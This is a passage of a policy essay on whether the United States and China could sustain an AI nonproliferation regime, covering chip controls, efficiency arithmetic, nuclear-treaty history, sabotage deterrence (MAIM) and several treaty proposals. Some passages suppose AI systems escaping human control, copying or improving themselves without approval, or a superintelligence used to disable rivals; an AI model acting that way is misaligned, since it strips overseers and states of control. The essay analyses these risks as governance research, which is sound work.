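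In the hundredfold example, at *e* = 3, the rival takes 2.6 years to match this year's best model, 3.1 years to match next year's, and 3.6 years to match the one after that. The lead grows, as McGuire expects. But if this year's model can design a pathogen, then 2.6 years from now the rival will still have one that can too.

The usefulness of denial therefore depends on whether the danger is absolute or relative. A pathogen is just as deadly however advanced the leader's AI has become, unless someone has used the intervening time to build defences. The same cyber capability, however, might be devastating one year and harmless three years later, because the other side's systems have improved. Military power is mostly relative. Denial is a reasonable tool against relative dangers, provided the government can keep the controls going. It delays absolute dangers by some months or years.

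### The same arithmetic for a universal regime

The formula also applies to treaties. Many proposals for a universal regime would forbid training runs above a certain amount of compute, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure capability. If members set the limit at a tenth of what a dangerous model needs today and never lower it, better methods would eliminate this margin in ln 10 / ln *e* years, which is 2.1 years at *e* = 3 and less than seven months at *e* = 60. After that, a member could build a dangerous model without exceeding the limit.

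Barnett, who works at MIRI and favours keeping open the option of restraining AI, accepts that this is a problem for the kind of regime he describes. Its members would have to keep lowering the limit and monitoring smaller clusters of chips, since it would eventually be possible to train a dangerous model on equipment that nobody monitors. At the extreme, one consumer graphics card would be enough, and he thinks regulating compute would probably be infeasible by then. To estimate roughly when that might happen, suppose a dangerous model takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today. A good gaming card can do perhaps 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in a year, allowing for the time it spends waiting for data. That is 100,000 times too little. Closing the gap through better methods alone would take about ten years at *e* = 3 and less than three at *e* = 60. It would take longer if small runs benefit less from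 new methods, as the experiments with the Transformer suggest.

A universal regime, however, can act on *e* itself. Under denial, the leader keeps improving its methods and releasing stronger models that others can learn from, which helps lower the rival's cost of reaching the threshold. If the leader stops too, followers have no newer model to distil. The members could also restrict research into efficiency, which Barnett thinks they would probably need to do to hold AI back for more than a few months. But restricting research in American laboratories would do little if Chinese laboratories continued the same work, and China's government has no reason to stop it for an agreement it hasn't joined.

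## Does a lasting regime need the rival inside it?

Mallaby thinks so. In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, he said any global agreement on AI has to center on a deal between the United States and China. In his view, if the two agreed on safety standards, other countries would have to sign up, because none of them has all the technology needed to build advanced AI independently. Without a deal, he expects Chinese companies to publish powerful models that criminals and terrorists can download.

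Written out in full, the case for including the rival runs as follows:

1. A dangerous threshold eventually becomes affordable to a major state outside the regime.
2. A rival that makes its own chips and publishes open-weight models can also supply others.
3. States that the leader refuses can therefore turn to the rival.
4. Nobody can force a nuclear-armed rival to comply at an acceptable risk.
5. So a regime without the rival lasts only as long as the leader's margin, meaning the time before the rival can reach the threshold itself.

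### Chips might stay scarce for long enough

A regime may only have to last until the danger has passed, for instance because defences are ready or developers have learned to make very capable AI reliably safe. If American controls keep China short of chips for that long, the regime does not need China's consent. Scher and Thiergart (2024) accept this possibility in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, even though their subject is how to check treaties. They say that with strong chip controls and very strong protection for model weights, Washington could manage the risk by regulating American companies, "at least in the short term".

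The shortage appears severe, based on McGuire's figures. He told Mallaby that, even on generous assumptions, Huawei will produce about 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. He also said that Nvidia's best chip is about five times better than Huawei's, and that the difference will be 17-fold in two years under Huawei's own plans.

But these figures compare China with a moving frontier, whereas a dangerous threshold is fixed. If a rival has a twenty-fifth of the compute it needs and doubles its supply each year, the waiting-time formula gives a delay of about 13 months at Ho's best guess for efficiency. The estimate is rough because a year's chip production isn't the same as the compute available for one training run. McGuire himself said that better algorithms could in theory let a small open-weight model on a home computer do any of the things that worry him, and that he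 didn't think anyone had good answers.

A rival could also get an advanced model without training one. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney judged that China could very likely steal a leading American model if it wanted to. It would then need only enough chips to run the model.

Scarcity is enough only if the danger passes within a year or two, or if the harm requires running a huge number of AI copies at once. Designing a pathogen probably meets neither condition.

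### China's own reasons for restraint

A rival that can supply others with advanced AI may not want to. McGuire said that releasing a model that makes biological weapons quickly and easily is "not in any government's interest at all". Mallaby agrees, and says China's government likes to regulate the internet and doesn't want criminals using AI against it. The head of one Chinese AI company told him they weren't sure how much longer they could keep publishing their models' weights. Mallaby thinks Beijing will probably restrict the technology at home once Chinese companies can match Mythos, an Anthropic model that outperforms people at some hacking tasks.

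Each government might therefore keep dangerous models from third parties without signing anything. How far this restraint would go depends on the danger. A pandemic could reach China wherever it started, so Beijing has much the same reason as Washington to keep pathogen-making models private. A cyberattack, however, has a chosen target, and Mallaby worries that China might restrict a hacking model at home but allow open-weight versions abroad, because they would destabilise Western computer systems. That would be risky, since criminals inside China could probably get the published weights too. But Beijing might trust its own defences, or it might instead give the model privately to a few friendly governments.

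Tacit restraint also leaves the threshold undefined. A Chinese company might publish the weights of a model that its own testers consider harmless but American testers would not, and nobody could recall the weights if the Chinese testers were wrong. Without an agreement, neither government is obliged to the other to test models before release.

A country that the United States turns away can get AI models from China more easily than chips. Chinese developers are short of chips, so Huawei can't spare many, and the country would struggle to get a large cluster from China at the moment. But it can download a Chinese model today without using up any of China's chips. The availability of Chinese models limits what the United States can achieve by restraining its own companies. Mallaby points out that if the United States banned open-weight models at home, the rest of the world could use Chinese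 ones.

### China outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The best evidence that a regime can manage without a major power is that China didn't join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature. McGuire pointed this out when Mallaby suggested the treaty as a model for AI. China had tested a bomb in 1964, so the treaty would have recognised it as a nuclear power from the start, but its government denounced the treaty as a way for the two superpowers to protect their monopoly.

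The treaty grew anyway, to about 140 members by 1990. In 1963 President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Between 1970, when the treaty took effect, and 1992, only India, Pakistan and South Africa are known to have gained the ability to make them, and South Africa had dismantled its bombs by then. Israel probably gained that ability before 1970. The treaty clearly didn't collapse, though nobody knows how many states would have gained nuclear weapons without it.

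The nuclear nonproliferation treaty survived with China outside it, even though China had acquired nuclear weapons four years before the treaty existed. This counts against the claim that a regime without the rival lasts only as long as the leader's technological lead. A regime can evidently survive an outsider that already has the technology, provided the outsider shares it with very few others.

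China helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, later wrote that in the early 1980s China had provided a bomb design and about 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for two bombs. China has never confirmed this. But when Libya gave up its weapons programme, it handed over bomb drawings that it had bought from Khan's smuggling network, and some of the text was in Chinese. Libya had been a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1975, so help that one non-member gave another had reached a state that had promised never to build a bomb.

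Pakistan might have built a nuclear weapon without China's help. A. Q. Khan had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and the United States dropped its objections during the Afghan war. Chinese assistance probably saved Pakistan several years.

Joining the treaty didn't immediately change China's behaviour, either. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets, a component of enrichment centrifuges. The United States considered sanctions, and in 1996 China promised not to help nuclear sites that were closed to international inspectors. Membership did, however, give Washington a rule to hold China to, which it had lacked in the 1980s.

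The United States' main rival, the Soviet Union, was inside the treaty. In the 1950s, before the treaty existed, it had helped China towards a bomb, then withdrew its support as the two countries fell out. As a member, it generally tried to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. Moscow told Washington, and South Africa abandoned the site under pressure from both superpowers and several European governments. In 1985 the Soviet Union got North Korea to join the treaty by promising it reactors, though North Korea later cheated and left. If the Soviet Union had been outside the treaty, it could have offered reactors, or even bombs, to states that Washington had refused.

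China's position in AI today is closer to the Soviet Union's in 1968 than to China's own at that time. China was then poor and isolated, with almost no nuclear industry to export. It is now the second power in AI and the main source of open-weight models. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's history shows that a regime can survive with a weaker power outside it, though with some leaks. The nuclear powers never tried to maintain a regime without the other superpower, so that history doesn't show whether one could survive.

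Leaks would also do more damage in AI than in nuclear weapons technology. Even with China's help, Pakistan needed years of work and a large industrial programme to build a bomb, whereas someone can download a leaked model within a day.

### Sabotage in place of consent

A lasting regime may need the rival's compliance but not its agreement. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes how Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called for an international moratorium on frontier AI in 2023. He argued that if a country outside the agreement broke the limits, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

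Governments have been reluctant to cripple a large country's weapons programme. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that the United States considered doing this to China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided against it, even though China had no bomb at first and couldn't have struck American cities. By outside estimates, China now has at least 600 nuclear warheads.

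Hendrycks and his co-authors think threats of more limited sabotage could work. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither side launches nuclear weapons because each expects the other to retaliate. MAIM instead relies on attacking a dangerous project before it succeeds.

Suppose the United States lets AI systems design their own successors with almost no human involvement, hoping to reach superintelligence within a year. China fears that the United States will dominate it or lose control of what it builds. China hacks the data centres to ruin the training run. If that fails, it cuts their power, and in the extreme case it fires missiles at them. If the United States expects this, it has a reason not to start. The same applies with the two countries reversed.

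To make this less dangerous, governments would tell each other which projects they would sabotage and how they would escalate. They would build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and would not protect them so heavily that only a major attack could disable them.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that MAIM would deter anyone as reliably as nuclear retaliation does. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a country could approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. It could also hide the work or spread it over many sites. Sabotaging a rival's project might also start a war. They note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of a nuclear response.

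In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes how spies could raise a false alarm or miss a real advance. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. Or they might watch the chips closely and miss a new algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US officials with a model built with far less infrastructure than its American competitors. If each country thinks the other might attack on such poor evidence, each has a reason to attack first.

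Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that a race to superintelligence would create these dangers with or without MAIM. They suggest fully automated AI research as a red line, and expect it to take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to react. Vague threats can also deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid.

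This is a good answer to the complaint about vagueness. It's less convincing about mistakes, which are just as dangerous if they would have happened anyway.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney later put numbers on the argument. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to disempower it. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months and, if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. These are one person's guesses, but multiplied together they give MAIM only about a 25 per cent chance of working.

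MAIM is also poorly suited to stopping the spread of AI. A Chinese company that publishes a model able to design a pathogen isn't trying to dominate the world, and once people have downloaded the model, destroying a data centre won't remove their copies. To prevent such a release, the United States would have to sabotage Chinese training runs early and often, over a much less obvious threat than domination.

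Even for superintelligence, sabotage may be only a route to an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation", because governments that fear sabotage have a reason to let others inspect their work. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably also limit its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown.

Some people known as China hawks have come to a similar view. NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*, from July 2026, discusses one of them, the AI policy analyst Jeremie Harris. He wants the United States to check powerful models carefully before release, but fears that China would race ahead in the meantime. He concludes that Washington will eventually need either a treaty or "sub-threshold warfare", meaning attacks short of open war. He takes the treaty seriously even though he thinks it would be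 very hard to verify.

Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, have looked for less aggressive ways to keep the peace. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also aims to deter conflict by making a country's AI industry more resilient. Resilience could reduce the temptation to strike first, but it wouldn't make an unwilling China accept limits on its models.

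### A leader strong enough to enforce alone

The leader's advantage might also become permanent. If American developers built a superintelligence that reliably did what they intended, it could perhaps find every large computing cluster and disable dangerous projects without killing anyone. The regime would then need neither China's consent nor a treaty that either side could break. Only one government would have to be trustworthy, and supporters of this approach would rather trust a democracy alone than have to trust Beijing as well.

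Wildeford and Delaney take this option seriously without endorsing it. The United States could protect its data centres and threaten massive retaliation against anyone who sabotaged them. This would be risky, but it would preserve the possibility of a decisive American victory and a more liberal and democratic world order. They don't think it is obviously more dangerous than a MAIM regime that lacks clear rules.

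The leader could enforce a regime alone only with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning so much military strength that no rival could seriously resist. A few months' lead in today's AI doesn't provide that, so supporters count on self-improving AI to widen the lead. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei's view that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

Nuclear weapons may prevent this. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that a country could protect its nuclear arsenal with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. According to Delaney, a government can keep its nuclear command systems off outside networks, and an attempt to block missile launches with tiny drones would probably miss some, potentially leaving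 dozens of warheads for retaliation. A leader facing that risk would hesitate to shut down Chinese data centres by force.

The rival would also have to sit still while the leader got this far. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows with a mathematical model why it might not. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the value of winning is greater than

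*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*

Here *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used, *D* is the damage from retaliation if the attempt fails, and *I* is the loss from making the attempt itself. If *D* is 100 and *I* is small enough to ignore, an attacker with a 50 per cent chance of success needs a prize worth more than 100. With a 10 per cent chance, the prize must be worth more than 900. A country whose weapons would survive an attack can therefore safely wait.

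In the model's AGI race, waiting offers the follower no such protection, so it has little to gain from restraint. If the leader's AGI is aligned, meaning it does what the leader intends, the leader dominates the follower completely; otherwise, both are ruined.

The model assumes that AGI brings total domination, an assumption Fearon doubts. But China might act on that belief even if it were false. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

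A small lead is therefore not enough to enforce a regime, while a growing one gives China more reason to act before the lead becomes decisive. The United States might reach a decisive lead before China acted if its lead grew very fast or China failed to notice. It would also need to have made the superintelligence safe. This is possible, but relying on it would be very risky.

### Why China would want the United States bound

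The same argument looks even stronger from China's perspective. The United States would probably reach any dangerous threshold first, so a regime without it would have no margin. The United States also already supplies other countries with chips and models, and China can't force it to stop.

Washington could offer to join as an enforcer and promise not to misuse its lead, but its rivals would have little reason to trust that promise. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes, and China has no more reason to be. Delaney explains that such a promise would have to hold after the United States had gained a decisive advantage, when nobody could punish it for breaking it.

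As a possible remedy, he suggests that American developers could build their AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block attempts to create a new AI without that safeguard. He thinks Washington may be reluctant to restrict itself that much. China would also need some way to check that the safeguard existed and worked.

A promise of good behaviour wouldn't protect China from accidents either. If an American company lost control of a superintelligence, China could suffer as much as the United States. China therefore has two reasons to want a limit on what American companies build, and to want it in force before they build a superintelligence. If the limit applied only to China, joining the regime would mean voluntarily accepting a denial control.

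China might not insist on equal limits in every kind of regime. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a recognised nuclear power and has tolerated a much larger American arsenal ever since because it could still retaliate. It could probably also accept an agreement that kept pathogen-designing models away from terrorists while both governments remained free to build AI for themselves. But it has far more reason to demand an equal limit on AI that might take away its ability to retaliate.

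## What bargain could bring both powers in

A government will join an agreement on AI only if it expects, rightly or wrongly, to do better inside than outside. Any bargain has to meet that condition for both the United States and China, since neither can safely force the other to sign.

### What each side must gain

For the rival, an agreement can bring benefits from the leader (*B*), such as chips, money or the use of AI models. It also brings relief from the leader's advance (*R*). If the United States stops short of superintelligence, China no longer has to fear what Washington might do with it. In return, the rival gives up its chance of catching up (*C*) and bears the cost of inspection (*I*), which includes the secrets that foreign inspectors might learn. It should join if

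*B* + *R* > *C* + *I*

The leader gains from the rival's restraint (*G*), because the rival can no longer overtake it or hand dangerous models to others. But the leader loses the advantage it expected from its lead (*A*), pays for the rival's benefits (*B*) and has to admit inspectors too (*I*). It should join if

*G* > *A* + *B* + *I*

So the rival needs benefits worth more than *C* + *I* − *R*, and the leader will give up less than *G* − *A* − *I*. A deal is possible only if the leader's maximum is above the rival's minimum.

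The table uses invented numbers to show how this might depend on the size of the lead, for an agreement that requires both sides to stop. Inspection lowers each side's payoff by 10.

| | 3-month lead | 9-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's relief (*R*) | 10 | 30 | 45 |
| Rival's lost chance of catching up (*C*) | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| **Least the rival will accept** | 50 | 10 | −25 |
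| Leader's gain from the rival's restraint (*G*) | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Advantage the leader gives up (*A*) | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| **Most the leader will pay** | 40 | 20 | −50 |
| Is a deal possible? | No | Yes, between 10 and 20 | No |

If the United States leads by three months, China thinks it may soon draw level and wants 50 to give up that chance. The United States has little advantage to lose, but it will pay only 40. If the lead is nine months, any payment to China between 10 and 20 suits both. If it is 24 months, China is worried enough to pay the United States 25 to stop, but the United States now expects to win outright and wants at least 50. A wider lead makes China more willing to deal and the United States less willing, so a deal can fail because the lead is too small or too large.

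China could offer to keep exporting rare earths, which would be worth something to Washington. Bresnick (2026) writes in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that Chinese export controls on these minerals scared the Trump administration into seeking a détente over technology. However, Beijing may prefer to use this leverage to get chips without accepting any limits on AI.

The two governments might also disagree about the size of the lead. If China thinks it is three months behind and the United States thinks it is 24 months ahead, each wants a payment of 50.

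A danger that both governments fear makes a deal easier to reach. Suppose each also thinks that stopping would spare it a risk of losing control of AI, and values this at 15. The rival's minimum falls by 15 and the leader's maximum rises by 15, which makes a deal possible in all three columns. Anyone proposing an agreement can therefore look for the right payment or rely on both governments fearing the danger enough that little payment is needed.

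### Easing chip controls for joint nonproliferation

Mallaby called removing or loosening the chip controls "a trade worth considering" if it secured a nonproliferation agreement, though he wouldn't drop them unilaterally. He had supported the controls in a long newspaper essay in January 2023, when he expected them to give the United States a big lead. By 2026 he thought they had achieved little. "They're six months behind. That's it," he told The Wire China.

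In return, both governments would review AI models before release and control how developers released them, much as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. Neither would allow powerful open-weight models. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Mallaby added that any other country that wanted AI could have it, as long as the supply didn't involve dangerous open-weight models. He modelled this offer on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of civilian nuclear power. The United States and China would otherwise remain free to build what they liked, although Mallaby could imagine separate limits on their arms race.

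The United States would let China have more chips, and in return China would stop releasing open-weight models, which have won its companies users around the world. Mallaby calls this a "big regime shift" for China. American developers would also have to stop releasing such models, and McGuire warned that an American ban could run into constitutional protections for free speech. Beijing's condition, that it keep its chance of catching up, looks fairly easy to meet because the extra chips would improve that chance, but Washington's condition is harder to meet.

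McGuire mainly objects that the United States would be trading access to chips for restraint that China should want anyway. He also fears that this access could undo the agreement. China has more people, data and energy than the United States, so with enough chips it might pull ahead, and he wouldn't trust it to keep the agreement if it did.

Mallaby responds to doubts about trust by pointing out that the United States made nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union even after Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba. He also thinks talks could begin with the export controls in place, though he says China understandably sees them as an "act of aggression". The Cold War example shows that governments can make agreements with rivals they distrust, but it also supports McGuire's case, because Washington got Moscow's signature on the Non-Proliferation Treaty without lifting the CoCom embargo.

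Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, raised a different objection with Mallaby. A nuclear weapon looks different from a civilian reactor, so negotiators can specify what a treaty forbids. The same AI model can do harmless and harmful work, which makes unacceptable uses much harder to define. Mallaby's terms partly avoid this problem, because it's easy to tell whether a company has published a model's weights. But the reviewers would still have to agree on how dangerous a model must be before they stop its release.

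If Mallaby is right about the importance of putting AI to use, a point he also makes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, giving up a six-month lead in models would be a smaller sacrifice for the United States. But easing the controls would be a larger one, because putting AI to work across an economy takes a huge number of chips.

### A joint halt

Researchers at MIRI have drafted a treaty that relies on fear. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Its members would ban training runs above a compute limit slightly below what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. They would also ban research that could get around this limit. People could still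 use existing models, and developers could still build narrow systems for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The two countries would start as the only members of an executive council that decides by consensus, so either could block the other. A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines. After that, the remaining members could still use sabotage or military force if the former member tried to build superintelligence. These terms are meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They would also make joining a much bigger decision, because a government that changed its mind couldn't return to the position it held before joining.

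Export controls would presume approval for AI chip sales between members and denial for sales to non-members. China would therefore gain access to chips that the United States now refuses to sell it. Exports of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both council members, so the United States could still keep ASML's machines out of China, and China could block their delivery to factories in the United States.

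The United States would concede less on chips under the draft treaty than under Mallaby's exchange. His exchange would let Chinese companies use American chips to train any model, subject to review before release, while the draft treaty would let them use the chips to run existing models but not to train any above the limit.

The drawbacks Scher and his co-authors list include giving up the American lead, losing the benefits of better AI, losses for industry and investors, and the risk that inspectors learn secrets. However, the lead in existing models might last. American companies could keep using models trained with far more compute than the limit, while Chinese companies could no longer train models to match them. The draft doesn't require American companies to share their models. The halt would greatly ease the pressure on China from American advances, but China would have to accept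 staying behind while the halt lasted.

Scher and colleagues accept that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to sign the treaty. They argue that leaders who understood the danger would act, since even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is far above the risk governments tolerate from anything else. They also suggest building up to the treaty in stages, starting with steps that require little sacrifice.

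I̶n the table's terms, they expect a shared fear large enough to outweigh everything else.

This may be right about what frightened leaders would do, but it leaves open how they would become frightened in time. The most persuasive evidence of danger would be a dangerous system, and according to Scher and colleagues, AI would be much harder to control once one existed, because governments would have to restrict running models as well as training them. A frightened government might also race harder if it thought its rival would build superintelligence anyway. Scher and colleagues answer that racing can't make anyone safe, because nobody knows how to control superintelligence. A leader would have to believe this about their own country's AI companies as well as the rival's.

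They also take seriously the objection that tracking researchers and chips would help authoritarian governments. They think the current path is worse because it could leave ten or fewer people in control of a superintelligence.

A slower race might be easier to agree on than a halt. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a plan by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four others to stretch the development of superintelligence over many years, "maybe a decade or so". They would also make AI companies more open about their work and spread power among more companies and countries. The leader would give up less, because it could still expect to reach superintelligence eventually. But the rival would get less relief, and both would have to agree on a safe speed.

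### Chips for countries that comply

Belfield proposed a Secure Chips Agreement in a paper dated September 2024 and released in July 2025. It would give countries access to chips in return for enforcing AI safety rules. An international agency would set the rules and check whether each country enforced them. The rules might require developers to assess the risks before a large training run, protect their models from theft and let independent testers examine a model before its release. Only countries that passed the check could import large numbers of the best AI chips, but those that failed could try again once they had fixed the problem.

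Belfield thinks the agreement needs active help at first from only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, because they control the chip supply chain. Others would then want to join to keep getting chips. A country couldn't just stockpile chips and leave, because chips go out of date within a few years or even months.

The importing countries would have to accept regulation and inspection. The main concession by the United States would be giving up its freedom to choose its customers. If the agency certified China, Washington would have to allow chip sales to China that it now blocks.

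Belfield raises the objection that China could see the agreement as another hostile act. He replies that it would improve on the existing controls, which offer China no way to earn access. That's a fair comparison, but it shows only that China would prefer the agreement to the controls, and China might still reject both.

One reason is that the agreement would do little to reduce the American lead. All members would promise to avoid "excessively risky" training runs, but the United States could stay ahead as long as it followed the safety rules. In the same paper, Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies jointly develop frontier AI and leave agreements with adversaries to the project's last phase. China might reasonably conclude that it would be letting in inspectors while its competitors joined forces.

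American chips may also be worth less to the Chinese government, which would sign the agreement, than to Chinese companies. In December 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported that Alibaba and Tencent were pressing for access to future H200 imports. But the government, which wants a domestic supply chain, had signalled that it would make customers keep using Huawei's products and let foreign chips fill the gaps.

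Belfield also expects critics to say that the agreement would encourage smuggling, homegrown chips and methods that need less compute. He replies that existing controls already encourage all three, and in 2024 he judged that smuggling was limited and Chinese self-sufficiency still years away. He admits that the scheme would be much less compelling if algorithms improved greatly. The rapid fall in training costs makes rewarding countries with chips a weaker way to keep them below a fixed threshold, though they would still want chips to run AI on a large scale.

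### Inspecting only the leader

All these proposals would put inspectors or reviewers in both countries. Scher and Thiergart describe a much less equal agreement in one of three short stories about the future. They consider the stories plausible but don't present them as predictions.

In one scenario, an American company working with the US government builds an AI system that can do almost all the work people do remotely. The United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips, and nobody has stolen the system. China fears that the Americans will use it to build something far more intelligent, and threatens war if they continue. To avoid a possible nuclear war, the two governments agree to let China check that American AI is advancing slowly. Inspectors do most of their work in the United States because most of the chips are there. China might also get the previous generation of American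 models or a share of the economic gains.

The United States makes nearly all the concessions in this bargain. It slows down, admits the inspectors and may also provide benefits, while China mainly withdraws its threat. This resembles the right-hand column of the table, where the leader has too much to lose to accept anything the rival can offer. China's threat changes that by making it much worse for the United States to stay outside the agreement.

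An American president would probably object that this rewards blackmail and lets Chinese officials into the country's most valuable laboratories. The justification in the story is that the alternative might be nuclear war. That would be a good reason to sign if Washington believed the threat, but it might not, because China's leaders would be risking their own country too. If the threat worked, China would also have a reason to use it again.

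As part of a bargain, the United States could share an older AI model with China. The model might be very useful to China, and the United States might lose little by sharing it, especially if China could soon train something similar itself. Sharing it would still require safeguards, since China could steal or copy a model it was allowed to run on its own computers.

A one-sided agreement would also be hard to sustain. The United States could accept light inspection of China only as long as China had too few chips to catch up. If Chinese factories kept adding chips while American developers slowed down, Washington would soon want inspectors in China as well, and the agreement would have to become more equal or end.

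### What Chinese officials and scholars have said

China's public position fits parts of Mallaby's exchange and conflicts with others. In October 2023 President Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls on countries to cooperate against the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals. It also opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The chip controls are an obvious target of that language. An agreement that eased the controls and restricted terrorists' use of AI would give Beijing two things it has asked for.

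Giving up open-weight models would be harder for China, which has presented open-source AI as a way to share the technology with poorer countries. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-source communities across borders, and in the same month Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Beijing would find it awkward to join the United States in telling developing countries that they could no longer download Chinese models.

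China's record on nuclear weapons suggests how it might respond to a joint halt. For years it has refused to join arms-reduction talks with the United States and Russia, arguing that the countries with by far the largest arsenals should cut theirs first. If it took the same view of AI, it would object to a treaty that stopped everyone at once and left the United States with the best models. It might be more willing to join if American companies had to share those models or switch some of them off.

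Some Chinese scientists favour firm limits. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, joined Western researchers in Beijing in signing a statement of "red lines" for AI. It said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction. This comes closer to the aims of a joint halt than anything the Chinese government has proposed, but the scientists were speaking for themselves.

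It's hard to tell how much influence people like them have. Mallaby spent eight days in China in 2026 and had about 30 conversations, in which people often raised AI safety before he did. One of these people was a university president advising an annual political meeting in Beijing on AI. But Mallaby was touring for his book about AI, so he was likely to meet people who had thought about the risks of AI. The book's translator told him not to read too much into these conversations, and said there was little willingness in the Communist Party to do "anything but accelerate".

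### Singer's case for narrower talks

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, rejects a chips-for-safety deal and calls a grand bargain to end the AI competition "neither realistic nor desirable". He doesn't argue the point at length, but his account of the two governments' first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, suggests one reason. The United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted.

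That is an American account, and it supports two conclusions. Mallaby could say that it shows what China wants, and therefore what the United States has to offer. Singer seems to worry that if chips are open to negotiation, China will treat safety as something to trade. The United States might then make concessions in return for promises that China never thought worth keeping for their own sake.

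Singer thinks the two countries can now talk about extreme risks without a concession, because China has begun to take those risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for such risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results were similar to his company's. Singer wants the governments to discuss how to test models, including how to organise the teams that try to make a model misbehave. They would withhold some information, such as specialist biological knowledge and their methods for getting a model to reveal sensitive data. AI companies would help decide what was safe to share.

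Talks like these easily meet the condition for both sides, because the United States would keep its lead and China would keep its chance of catching up. For the same reason, they relieve neither side's worries. China would still have to worry about American superintelligence, and either government could ignore what it learned. But the talks could help testers in the two countries agree on which models are too dangerous to publish.

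Scher and colleagues want much more than Singer but recommend a similar start. The steps they say governments could take now include setting up a US–China hotline for AI and joint standards for judging whether open-weight models could help someone make biological weapons. They and Singer disagree less about the next step than about whether to aim for a halt afterwards.

### What other countries would need

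An agreement between the United States and China alone wouldn't last. Scher and colleagues estimate that without worldwide enforcement, the next-closest country would catch up with the two leaders, probably within a couple of years. Singer adds that some of the most useful protections, such as better security at biological laboratories, have to be worldwide.

Most countries have little chance of building frontier AI, so they would give up less than China by joining. They would most need a reliable supply of AI. Mallaby would offer them AI services, Belfield would offer chips, and the draft treaty would let members buy chips and have them inspected. Any of these would be worth much less if Washington or Beijing could cut off the supply during an unrelated trade dispute. Countries that now download Chinese open-weight models would be especially wary, because nobody can take those models back.

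Other countries would probably also want a say. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China could together amend the rules for everyone, while other members could only make recommendations. Either power could also veto a surprise inspection, including one on its own territory. Belfield expects his proposed agreement to be called unfair, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty has been, and thinks that large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent limits on their access. Scher and colleagues would let more countries onto the executive council, though each new member with a veto would slow decisions.

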